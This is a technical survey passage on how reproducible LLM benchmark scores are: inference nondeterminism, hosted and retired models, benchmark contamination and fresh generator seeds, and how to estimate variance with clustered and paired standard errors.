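Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that batching is the main cause of changes in the order of additions between two identical requests. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order, so the answer to a question depends on how busy the server is. The paper also argues that a common explanation, that the many parallel parts of a graphics processor (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong, since repeating the same matrix multiplication on a GPU gives identical results every time.

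The Lab tested this by sending one request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times at temperature zero to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. It got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". When the Lab replaced the calculations with versions whose order does not depend on how many requests are processed together, all 1,000 answers were identical. Exact repetition is therefore possible on one's own hardware, but it is slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

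### How far scores move

Answers can differ in wording and still get the same score, as with the two descriptions of Feynman's birthplace, which are both correct. The effect on accuracy depends on the model and the test. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero in 12 setups, which combined two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 mathematics problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the setups, or nearly three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was only about 1 point. Accuracy varied more for models that write long chains of reasoning, presumably because a longer answer has more places to diverge. FP32, a more precise number format, almost eliminated the variation, but it needs more memory and computing time.

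These figures compare different setups. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests whether models can operate particle-physics software, instead repeated identical runs, giving each of ten locally served models the same tasks five times. Of 280 combinations of model and task, 49 changed between pass and fail at least once, but these changes largely cancelled out, and a model's average score typically moved by only about 1.3 points.

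Run-to-run differences cancel out less well when models act as agents and another model grades them. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran the same 95 tool-use tasks 23 times and got scores between 57.9% and 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If each result had been independent, with the same chance of passing, the standard deviation would have been about 4.7 points. So the scores varied about as much as they could without groups of tasks passing or failing together. This is partly because the grader writes new criteria for each task in every run. All of this variation occurred on identical tasks, and changing the seed would add more.

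### Hosted models

Researchers who use a hosted model usually can't choose the number format or the batch size, and sometimes can't choose the temperature either. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), which used language models to grade students' programming work, found that its GPT-5 models required a temperature of at least 1. When GPT-5 mini graded the same 23 assignments five times, one student's total varied by 6.5 points.

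Setting a sampling seed may not make a model's answers repeatable. *The Deterministic Seed Your Eval Suite Set That Your Provider Quietly Ignored*, a blog post on tianpan.co, describes how software between the user and the model can drop the seed without an error message. The post gives no figures for how often this happens, but it suggests a test in which the user sends one group of identical prompts with the same seed and another with different seeds, at a temperature above zero. If the answers vary equally in both groups, the seed is probably having no effect.

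The provider of a hosted model may also change its weights (the numbers that training produced), the way it splits text into tokens, its default instructions or the software that runs it (*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, 2026). In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026), an endpoint change at OpenAI on 20 November 2024 shifted a GPT model's root-mean-square error in predicting material properties by nearly half a unit within a day. *GardenBench* (2026) sends the same prompts every day, at a cost of less than $50 per full run, which can reveal such changes but can't restore the earlier model.

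### Retired models and saved answers

Providers also withdraw models. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, ranked eight models by how consistently they identified the structure of a prompt. The measurements ended on 11 June 2026. On 15 July the provider withdrew four of the eight, and by August ten of the fifteen models the study names were gone. These were open models, so a replicator could in principle download the weights and run them elsewhere, though not on the same serving system. A replicator can't do this with a retired closed model.

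Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs, so much of the analysis could be rechecked without running any model. The recheck showed, for instance, that a different but equally reasonable rule for merging repeated measurements changed the results of four of the eight models. But the saved outputs weren't enough to explain why one DeepSeek model had returned no successful answers. Sarkar came to suspect the study's own 60-second time limit, but by then the provider had retired the model, so this couldn't be tested.

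Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between rescoring stored answers and generating new ones in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks. When they rescored answers and changed only the rule for finding the final answer in a model's response, one score moved by 79.7 points, although the median effect was 1.3 points. Rescoring can't repair a fault that occurred while the model was writing. One benchmark's settings stopped generation at the first line break, which cut off a Qwen model before it had answered. Fixing this and making room for the model's reasoning raised its score by 85.9 points, but the model had to generate new answers because the old ones were empty.

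Regrading also requires the original grader. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use a language model to judge research proposals and require a full rerun under a new version number if anyone replaces the judge or its decision rule. A second judge ranked the models in the same order but agreed with the first on only 86.1% of the comparisons where the order of presentation made no difference. A provider can withdraw a hosted judge like any other hosted model, so the judge's verdicts are worth saving too.

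### A minimal record

The record below is short enough to publish with every score.

| Entry | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| Code commit (the identifier of one exact version of the generator's code) | Someone has edited a template, an answer rule or the order of the draws |
| Environment: versions of Python and all libraries, type of processor, and Python's hash setting | An upgrade or another machine has changed the random numbers or the order of a set |
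| Settings actually used for each model | The program has made the items smaller or easier for one model |
| Seed list, with the rule that assigns seeds to items | The replicator has used the wrong seed, or the right seeds in the wrong order |
| Hashes of the questions and the answers | The items differ for any reason, including one that nobody foresaw |
| Model version, provider and date of the run | The provider has changed or retired the model behind a name |
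| Sampling settings: temperature, sampling seed, output limit, stop rules and, for local models, number format, GPUs and batch size | The software has cut answers short, or has chosen or calculated tokens differently |
| Grader: the rule for finding the answer, plus any judge model and its instructions | The same answer has received a different mark |
| Raw outputs from every run | The original grading was wrong, or the model is no longer available |

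A replicator who gets a different score can use the record to find out why. The first step is to compare the hash of the regenerated items with the recorded one. If the hashes differ, the cause lies in the code, the environment, the settings or the seeds. If they match, the next step is to regrade the saved outputs. A result that differs from the published score points to the grader or an arithmetic error. If regrading reproduces the published score, the difference comes from the new answers, and the replicator should compare the model version and sampling settings, then run the test several times to see how much the score varies between runs. If the model is closed and has been retired, the replicator can't go further than regrading.

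## What new seeds protect against and what they leave exposed

How much a fresh seed protects a test depends on what the model has already learned. For the train questions, there are four possibilities.

| What the model has learned | Example | Does it still help on a fresh seed? |
|---|---|---|
| An exact item | 14 km/h for 9 hours, then 77 km more: the answer is 203 km | Only if the same item comes up again |
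| A template | In a train question, multiply the first two numbers and add the third | Yes |
| The generator's whole distribution | All of the generator's templates, with their usual wording and range of numbers | Yes |
| A general skill | Working out distances from speeds and times in any question | Yes, as it should |

A fresh seed only removes the advantage of having memorised exact items. Suppose a train travels at 14 km/h for 9 hours, then goes back 77 km, and the question asks how far it is from its starting point. A model that knows only a template that adds the distances will answer 203 km instead of 49 km. A model that has practised on the generator's whole distribution will get this right if the generator has a template in which trains turn round. But it may still fail on a textbook question with half hours, which the generator never produces. Keeping the seed private solves neither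 problem if the generator is public, since a model can learn the templates from items generated with any seed.

### How often new items repeat old ones

Chen and colleagues propose two measures of how well a generator avoids repeats. The collision rate is the average share of one generated test that also appears in another:

$$\text{Collision rate} = \mathbb{E}_{i \neq j}\left[\frac{|D_i \cap D_j|}{|D|}\right]$$

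Here $D_i$ and $D_j$ are two separately generated tests and $|D|$ is the number of items in a test. The other measure, repeat trials, is the average number of new tests an organiser would have to generate before together they contained every item of an old one.

If a test containing 1,000 of the 100,000 possible train questions leaks, each question in a new test has a 1% chance of being a leaked one, so about ten of the new 1,000 will be repeats. A model that had memorised every leaked answer but could not do arithmetic would score about 1%. It would take about 750 new tests for every leaked question to reappear at least once, because the last few take a long time to come up.

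One leaked test therefore does very little harm. The situation is different if a developer runs the generator and trains on a million random items. The chance that a particular item never comes up is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{100000}\right)^{1000000} \approx e^{-10} \approx 0.000045,$$

so the training data contains about 99.995% of all possible items. Only four or five of the 100,000 are missing, and a fresh test of 1,000 has a 96% chance of containing none of those. The collision rate is still 1%, because it compares two tests with each other and ignores how many items the developer has generated.

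Larger generators avoid this problem. The hardest arithmetic level in DyVal has 28 trillion possible trees, so a million draws would cover about one in 28 million. But two different seeds can still produce the same item, so seeds can't ensure that no two items are identical, although Stojanovski and colleagues write that Reasoning Gym ensures this. A single test of 1,000 random train questions has a more than 99% chance of containing a duplicate.

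The number of possible items also overstates variety when many items need the same steps. The train template has 100 speeds and 10 durations, so its 100,000 items contain only 1,000 different multiplications, all of which can be solved with the same rule.

| Random items in training | Share of items seen | Share of multiplications seen | Share of templates seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 63% | 100% |
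| 10,000 | 9.5% | 99.995% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 100% | 100% |

By the time a model has seen 1% of the items, it has met most of the multiplications and the only template.

A generator may vary superficial details while the task stays the same, and a few developers check for this. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) warn of the problem in *TRON*, for which they built 520 generators of visual puzzles for training models. They produced items from each generator with four seeds at each of four difficulty levels, and compared the images, wording and answers. They also looked for generators that nearly duplicated each other. On the resulting diversity score, 435 of the 520 generators got one of the top two grades, so about one in six did not.

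Task variety also seems to matter for training. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares a model trained on 20,000 generated programming problems of one type with the same model trained on 20,000 problems spread over four types. The model trained on four types did better on mathematics tests outside the training data.

### What models learn from leaked items

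Changing only the numbers in a problem is very close to using a fresh seed. The benchmark GSM-Symbolic does this with templates made from GSM8K questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues changed the numbers in the leaked MATH problems, even models trained on 316 copies of the test lost their gains, so these small models had learned the specific problems rather than their templates.

Memorised solutions were also fragile. When the researchers raised the sampling temperature from 0 to 1, the scores of heavily contaminated models fell by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for lightly contaminated ones. Presumably one wrong token was enough to divert a model from a memorised solution.

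Larger models that can already do some of the task learn more from a leak. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) split three benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on one half and tested it on both. The training items were either exact copies of benchmark items or "semantic duplicates", which look different but need the same solution. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied worked answers. They also tested the model on a control benchmark from a similar field to see whether any gain went beyond the original benchmark.

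| Training items | Score before | Half used in training | Other half | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories), exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3% → 27.7% |
| MuSR, most heavily altered duplicates | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% | 28.3% → 29.8% |
| MBPP (short Python problems), exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3% → 49.2% |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3% → 67.0% |
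| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles), exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1% → 49.5% |

The half that the researchers left out of training serves as a fresh seed, since it comes from the same source but contains different items. For MuSR, testing on new items would have removed almost none of the roughly 21-point gain. Training on exact copies of MBPP problems raised the score by 17 points on the leaked half and by only 2 on the other, so new items would have removed most of that gain. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP problems raised scores on both halves and on HumanEval, a different programming test, which looks more like a real improvement in programming.

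Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain "shallow generalization" when it reaches new items from the same benchmark but not related benchmarks. MuSR is their clearest example, but its control was too hard to be very informative. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the control before any training, close to the 24% or so expected from random guessing, so a model could have become somewhat better at such problems without a noticeable change in its score. The ZebraLogic result is also uncertain, because about half of that test was already in Olmo 3's training data, and semantic duplicates of its puzzles barely helped or even did harm.

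In a second experiment, the same researchers estimated how often semantic duplicates occur naturally in training data and matched that rate, giving each leaked MuSR item four duplicates among 10,000 training examples. Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 10 to 11 points higher on the half that hadn't leaked than models trained without the duplicates, though for Olmo, part of the gap came from the comparison model getting worse. So even an accidental leak can raise scores on items that never leaked.

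One might hope to protect a test by rewriting it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor’s New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested 20 ways of doing this on five benchmarks and ten models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. They first used three detection methods to pick models that showed no sign of contamination, then trained each model on the original questions. In the mild version, they mixed the questions with 20,000 other examples and went through the data once. In the intensive version, they trained on the questions alone, three times over. They then measured what they call contamination resistance:

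$$\text{Resistance} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[x_i \neq y_i]$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the model answered rewritten question $i$ correctly before the contamination and 0 if it didn't, and $y_i$ is the same score after the contamination. If 15 of 100 results change, the resistance is 0.85.

After intensive contamination, the original MMLU questions had a resistance of 0.852. Replacing words with synonyms gave 0.859, almost no improvement, and combining six kinds of rewriting gave 0.889. None of the 16 methods that kept the meaning of the questions was significantly better than leaving them unchanged on all five benchmarks. The other four methods used a language model to write new questions based on the old ones. They scored between 0.893 and 0.965 and were significantly better on both benchmarks where Sun and colleagues tested them.

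Changing what a question asks therefore protects a test better than changing how it is asked, which favors fresh seeds. But the new questions also measured something a little different. On MMLU, a clean model got the same result on the old and new versions of a question only 66% to 70% of the time. Resistance is also a crude measure, because it counts every changed result against the rewritten test, even when the result changed because the model learned something useful.

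A check for memorised items may miss other kinds of learning. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) used language models to write new multiple-choice questions from textbooks, then hid one wrong option and asked three leading models to guess it. The models succeeded much less often than on older benchmarks. This is good evidence that they hadn't memorised the new questions, but a model that had practised on thousands of similar questions could also have failed to guess the hidden options.

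### Reasoning Gym: one set of generators for training and testing

Stojanovski and colleagues built Reasoning Gym mainly for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this training, a model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and the model is adjusted to make responses like the successful ones more likely. This requires a huge supply of problems with reliable answers, which generators provide. The generators are public, so anyone can use the same ones to both train and test a model.

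To find out what a model learns from such training, Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on several tasks from one category and tested it on a different task from the same category. The score rose from 5.0% to 16.7% in algebra, from 52.3% to 59.7% in algorithms, from 89.7% to 96.0% in arithmetic and from 0% to 3.3% in games. In cognition it rose by 2.0 points. The model had not practised the test templates, so the gains can't come from knowing them. However, each figure comes from three runs on the same 50 problems, so the gain in cognition amounts to about three more correct answers out of 150.

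The gains across categories were larger. A model trained only on algorithmic tasks went from 23.8% to 52.9% in algebra and from 0.8% to 23.2% in geometry, while training on games or algebra slightly lowered scores on the ARC abstract puzzles. Some of the improvement may have come from better formatting, since an answer the checking program can't find gets no credit. The training also rewarded the correct output format, and rewards rose sharply at the start as the models learned it.

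Results on outside benchmarks are harder to explain this way. After training on Reasoning Gym's algebra, arithmetic and geometry tasks, the Qwen model's score on MATH rose from 48.5% to 58.2%. Its score on GSM8K rose only from 76.2% to 76.7%, well within the standard error of about 1.2 points. A Llama model of similar size gained 1.1 points on MATH and 0.5 on GSM8K. So most of the evidence for transfer to established tests comes from the Qwen model's gain on MATH.

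MATH is a poor benchmark for judging Qwen models. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a subset of MATH. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, while Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8%. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", a related Qwen model wrote the rest of the question and then the correct answer, 7. On a newer test, none of these models completed any problem from its first 60%.

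Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its MATH-500 score went up, even though such rewards should teach a model nothing. They then wrote a generator of random arithmetic expressions to guarantee that the items were newer than the model. When they used these items for training and testing, correct rewards improved the score but random ones didn't. The fresh items therefore separated a gain that depended on familiar problems from one that came from learning.

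These results don't prove that the MATH gain in Reasoning Gym came from memory. Wu and colleagues didn't test the 3-billion-parameter model. They also found that random rewards helped the Instruct version of the 7-billion-parameter model much less than the base version, and Stojanovski and colleagues used an Instruct model with correct rewards. Still, a gain of 9.7 points on a benchmark that related models have partly memorised is weak evidence that the model got better at mathematics in general, especially when Llama gained so little.

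TRON provides better evidence that models can learn general skills from generated tasks. Yang and colleagues trained three models on its puzzles and tested them on ten outside visual reasoning benchmarks. Average scores rose by 2.5 to 3.1 points, and no model got worse on any benchmark. The gains are small but much more consistent than those from Reasoning Gym.

### Does this kind of training spoil the test?

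Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish between training on the test data, which they regard as wrongful, and using knowledge of the test's tasks during training, which they don't. Practising on a public generator with seeds that the organiser won't use belongs in the second category. But they argue that this kind of training still distorts comparisons between models. If one model has practised on a million train questions and another has never seen one, the difference in their scores may reflect practice more than ability.

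Training on the test task can affect scores enough to change conclusions about progress. On MMLU, newer models appeared to outperform older ones trained with the same amount of computing power. Three researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems found that this advantage disappeared once they adjusted for training on the test task. With a public generator, an organiser who can train the models could make a similar adjustment by training them all on the same practice questions before the test.

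The opposite view is that training on many generated problems is ordinary learning. Pupils learn long division by doing hundreds of divisions, and a large enough supply of varied problems makes a general method more useful than memory. *DiscoGen* (2026) describes the same idea in older research on game-playing agents, where training on many generated levels helps an agent cope with new levels from the same generator. Some people go further, arguing that developers should bring every common task into the training data so that performance on unfamiliar tasks hardly matters. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that this is a serious objection to their work. They reply that developers who take this approach should say so openly, and that even perfect performance within the training distribution may not carry over to problems outside it.

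Both sides are right about different uses of the score. If a company wants a model to answer questions about trains, and the generator produces the kind of question its customers ask, then a high score on a fresh seed is the evidence it needs, however the model reaches its answers. But it is misleading to present that score as a measure of reasoning in general.

### Held-out generators, harder settings and outside tasks

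To show that a model has learned more than how to handle one generator, organisers have to change more than the seed. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) trains an agent on three families of generated environments, then tests it on new environments from those families, eight unfamiliar families, much longer tasks and outside benchmarks. If scores rose only on new environments from the three training families, the agent might have learned little more than their templates. A gain on the eight unfamiliar families would rule that out, though the same people built all the families, which may share design habits.

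Unfamiliar templates can make a big difference in tests of whether models follow precise instructions. IFEval, a popular benchmark, has about 540 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a length limit or the use of capital letters. According to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), it has only 25 types of requirement. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced IFBench, which tests 58 types chosen to be new to the models. It found that most models had overfitted to a small set of types and struggled with the rest, which new prompts using the same 25 types would not have revealed.

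Publishing a benchmark, however, exposes its held-out templates. Once IFBench was public, developers could write training problems for its types too. *LIFT* (2026) notes that the benchmark came with a training set that uses automatic checks as rewards.

Deciding how different the held-out tasks should be is also difficult. *GDPevo* (2026), which tests whether agents learn from experience with business tasks, points out that if the practice tasks demonstrate the test procedure, the agent may improve just by reusing a template. If the practice and test tasks have nothing in common, a lack of improvement doesn't show that the agent can't learn. It therefore spreads individual rules over five practice tasks and combines them differently in five test tasks, after recording which parts of the test the practice should help with. A generator of train problems could similarly teach stops in one template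 and return journeys in another, then test journeys that have both.

Harder settings are simpler to arrange, since most generators already have them, but the results are easy to misread. When Stojanovski and colleagues moved from easy to hard settings, the score of OpenAI's o3-mini dropped by 71.9% on code tasks and 33.8% on graph tasks. They suggest that models may be applying solution templates rather than reasoning robustly. But a model with a sound method also makes more mistakes in a longer calculation. A more informative test is to train a model only on easy settings and see whether its score on hard ones improves. If it does, the model has learned something that works beyond the range it practised on, although this could still be the same template applied to bigger numbers.

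Outside tasks come closest to testing a general skill, because different people wrote them for different purposes. They work only if the model hasn't memorised them, so an organiser should first try something like Wu and colleagues' test with half-finished questions. Spiesberger and colleagues add that the model should score well above chance on the outside task before training, or an unchanged score afterwards will mean very little. The tasks also have to use the skill being tested. A model that has really learned to work out distances should do better on physics exam questions about speed, but there is no reason to expect improvement in history.

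## How much scores change from one seed to the next

A new seed changes a model's score even if the model has memorised nothing, because some items are harder than others and the model doesn't always answer the same item the same way. An organiser needs to know how large these chance differences are before drawing conclusions from a gap of two or three points.

### Templates, instances and runs

Suppose a test has $T$ templates. The generator draws $m$ items, or instances, from each template, and the model answers every instance $r$ times. The variance of its average score is

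$$V = \frac{A}{T} + \frac{B}{Tm} + \frac{C}{Tmr}.$$

The square root of $V$ is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured score and the score an endless test would give.

$A/T$ comes from the choice of templates, and $A$ is the variance of a model's success rates across templates. For example, a model might get 90% of train questions right but only 40% of questions about splitting a bill. More instances per template don't reduce this term, because they add no information about templates that the test leaves out. $B/(Tm)$ comes from the choice of instances, and $B$ is the average variance of their success rates within a template. $C/(Tmr)$ comes from run-to-run variation, and $C$ is the average variance of a model's marks on the same instance.

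A new seed redraws the instances and makes the model answer again. Seed-to-seed variation therefore normally includes $B$ and $C$ but not $A$.

For an example, assume that $A = 0.12$, $B = 0.04$, $C = 0.05$, $T = 100$ and $r = 1$. (With right-or-wrong marking, the three values must add up to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the average score. Here they add up to 0.21, which fits a model that scores 70%.)

| Instances per template | Standard error if the templates are a sample of a wider skill | Standard error if the templates are the whole target |
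|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 points | 3.0 points |
| 5 | 3.7 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 3.6 points | 0.9 points |
| 50 | 3.5 points | 0.4 points |

The last column applies when no other templates matter, so it leaves out $A/T$. A company whose customers ask exactly these 100 kinds of question can use it, and would find 50 instances of each template useful. Anyone who presents the score as a measure of arithmetic needs the middle column, where 50 times as many items reduce the standard error only from 4.6 to 3.5 points. Even that is probably optimistic, since authors write the templates they happen to think of rather than drawing them at random.

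The missing $A$ probably also explains why scores on the 50 GSM-Symbolic sets, which share 100 templates, varied less than scores on independent questions would, as *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) points out.

To estimate $A$, $B$ and $C$ separately, an organiser needs at least two instances per template and two runs per instance. The spread between runs gives $C$, the additional spread between instances gives $B$, and the additional spread between templates gives $A$. Many benchmarks use only one run. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks with language model judges, uses three runs and notes that a single-run design can't measure its own noise floor. *Brittlebench* (2026) alters the wording of existing questions and runs each version once, so its estimate of how sensitive models are to wording includes any run-to-run variation.

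*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to reduce $C$. Suppose a model's chance of getting a true-or-false item right varies evenly between 0 and 1 across the test. Differences between items then contribute 1/12 to the variance, and the randomness of the answers contributes 1/6. At temperature zero the randomness disappears, but each item is now either always right or always wrong, so the differences between items contribute 1/4. The total is unchanged, but the part that reruns can't reduce has tripled. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found something similar on CRUXEval, a test of code understanding. Most of the noise came from the answers at temperature 0.8 and from the questions at 0.2, while the total hardly changed.

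The formula also leaves out choices that stay the same throughout a test, such as the scoring method. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that the effects of these choices don't shrink as the number of items grows. It recommends reporting how much the score changes under other reasonable choices.

### Items from one template are not independent

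A test with 100 templates and 50 instances of each has 5,000 items. Treating the items as independent gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.21/5000}$, or 0.65 points. If the templates are a sample of a wider skill, the correct figure is 3.5 points, more than five times as large. A model that misreads a template will get most of its 50 instances wrong, so the 50 results are closer to one piece of evidence than to 50.

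In the example, the correlation between two instances of the same template is

$$\rho = \frac{A}{A+B+C} = \frac{0.12}{0.21} \approx 0.57.$$

The true variance is $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times the naive one, or 29 times for 50 instances, so the 5,000 items contain about as much information as 172 independent ones.

Analysts can correct for this without knowing $A$, $B$ or $C$ by using clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences that Miller recommends for language model tests. In a test with $n$ items, let $s_{i,c}$ be the score on item $i$ of template $c$ and $\bar{s}$ the average score. Then

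$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c} - \bar{s})\Big)^2}.$$

The inner sum adds the deviations within a template before squaring. The sum is large if most of them have the same sign, but unrelated deviations largely cancel.

Miller applied the method to existing tests. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, much like a benchmark with 250 templates and ten instances of each. Clustering raised the standard error on MGSM from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

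Clustering items by template can change a conclusion. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) trained a small model in rounds on problems that the model proposed itself, and tested it on 889 items from 25 templates. The third round raised scores by an average of 5.7 points across four training lineages. With clustering, the 95% interval for the gain included zero in three lineages and ran from 2.7 to 13.6 points in the fourth, where the gain was 8.1 points. Treating the 889 items as independent would have made the evidence from each lineage look much stronger than it was. The gain is probably still real, because the average gain across all four lineages on a separate, fresh exam was 2.9 points, with an interval from 1.1 to 5.0.

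Twenty-five templates is also a small sample for this method. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the usual confidence intervals, including clustered ones, are unreliable for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred data points. *The Frontier Must Grow* partly allows for this by using Student's t-distribution, which gives wider intervals.

*ASyMOB* (2025), an algebra benchmark that makes many variants of 100 original questions, argues that treating each original question as a single observation would be too cautious, because the variants differ. It estimates how many independent questions its variants are equivalent to after adjusting for how hard other models found each question. That adjustment removes much of what $A$ measures. It makes sense for comparing models, since they are all tested on the same hard questions, but it would make the error on one model's score look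 too small.

### Comparing two models on the same items

Most readers want to know which of two models is better. A test can answer this more precisely than it can measure either model alone, because an item that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, and the shared difficulty cancels when the analyst subtracts the scores. If the template effects of the two models have a correlation of $\rho_A$ and their instance effects a correlation of $\rho_B$, the variance of the difference is

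$$V_{\text{diff}} = 2\left[\frac{A(1-\rho_A)}{T} + \frac{B(1-\rho_B)}{Tm} + \frac{C}{Tmr}\right].$$

Run effects don't cancel, because the two models answer independently. Giving the models different seeds makes $\rho_B$ zero, and giving them different templates makes both correlations zero. The table continues the example, assuming correlations of 0.75 for templates and 0.5 for instances.

| What the two models share | Standard error of the difference, 1 instance per template | With 50 instances |
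|---|---|---|
| Templates and items (same seed) | 4.5 points | 2.5 points |
| Templates only (separate seeds) | 4.9 points | 2.5 points |
| Neither (separate templates) | 6.5 points | 4.9 points |

One fresh seed shared by all models therefore keeps most of the benefit of a fixed one. A fixed seed is better only for comparisons with models from earlier rounds, where the difference is between 4.5 and 4.9 points. Changing the templates does far more harm than changing the seed.

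The assumed correlations seem realistic. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many tests the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single model's score. The two are also close in the example, at 4.5 points for the paired difference and 4.6 for a single model's score.

The analyst gets this benefit only by subtracting the scores item by item, not by comparing two separately calculated error bars. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models near 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison, but by only 8 in a paired one. Combining pairing with averaging over many answers per problem lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, does paired and clustered calculations from item-level results.

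Pairing also requires the models to have received the same items. A shared seed doesn't guarantee this if the program shrinks problems for some models, as BeyondBench does. BeyondBench also gives proprietary models 100 items per task and open models 1,000, so at most a tenth of an open model's items can be paired with a proprietary model's.

### What benchmarks have measured

In BeyondBench, Srivastava and colleagues report a mean standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points across three evaluations of each model, with seeds 42, 123 and 456. The tasks stayed the same, but each seed produced new items and the models answered again, so the figure includes instance and run variation but not template variation. The standard deviation averaged 0.45 points for proprietary models and 2.98 points for open models with fewer than 7 billion parameters.

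The formula can't explain all of this. GPT-5 scored 97.3% on the 29 easy tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.31 points. With 100 items per task, 2,900 independent items would give a standard deviation of about 0.30 points, close to the measured value. The smallest Llama model scored 16.5% on the same tasks, with a standard deviation of 4.65 points. If it answered 1,000 items per task on each seed, independent items and answers would give a standard deviation of at most 0.22 points.

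Srivastava and colleagues suggest that small models are sensitive to which problems they get, but such effects should average out over 29,000 items. Either the three evaluations used far fewer items than the main one, or something changed for a whole evaluation at once, such as the size of the problems or how the program parsed the answers. The effect of a change to a whole evaluation doesn't shrink with more items, so an organiser who finds such an effect should look for its cause before adding items.

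Three seeds are also too few to measure one model's variation well. If scores follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be between half and six times the one calculated from three values. BeyondBench's 95% interval for the smallest Llama's overall score runs from −0.6% to 16%, although a score can't be negative.

Wang recommends estimating run-to-run variation from individual items rather than from total scores, by calculating the variance between runs for each item and then averaging over the items. In a simulation with 100 items and five runs, the estimate based on total scores had about 500 times the variance of the item-level estimate. The item-level method assumes that chance affects each item separately. Comparing the two estimates is a useful check on this assumption, because a much larger estimate from the total scores suggests that something shifted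 a whole run.

Other benchmarks report variation that sounds similar but has different sources. *DERELAB* (2026) generates tests of reasoning with rules that have exceptions. ArxivRollBench, from *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025), turns scientific articles into questions about the order of passages, missing text and what comes next. *FindStatBench* (2026) asks models to write code from mathematical descriptions.

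| Source | What the researchers repeated | Result | Variation included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | 3 seeds per model | Mean standard deviation 2.3 points | Instances and runs |
| *DERELAB* | 20 seeds, 8 models | Intraclass correlation 0.949 | Instances and runs |
| *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* | 32 seeds, 1 model, same articles | Standard deviation below 1 point, range about 2.5 | Instances and runs |
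| *FindStatBench* | 3 runs of 1 model on 500 fixed tasks | Standard deviation 0.82 points by task | Runs only |

DERELAB's intraclass correlation of 0.949 means that about 95% of the variance in scores comes from lasting differences between models and test conditions. If those differences have a standard deviation of 20 points, scores still vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, enough to reverse the order of two similar models. The researchers found no significant differences between the 20 seeds, which is good evidence that no seed was unusually easy or hard, but they tested only the easy level.

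*FindStatBench* reports stability "across seeds", where the seeds control how the model samples its answers and the tasks stay the same. It concludes from this that a 0.92-point gap between two models is within the noise. That conclusion is safe, because varying the tasks as well would only add noise. But the same result couldn't show that a 3-point gap would hold on new tasks.

### How many templates, instances and runs

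Miller gives a formula for the number of independent questions needed to detect a difference of $\delta$ between two models. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level,

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, v}{\delta^2},$$

where $v$ is the variance of the difference on one question. Miller's example, with a 3-point difference, arrives at 969 questions and the advice that new tests should have at least 1,000. It uses $v = 1/9$, but its stated assumptions (scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5) give 1/12, which would require about 727.

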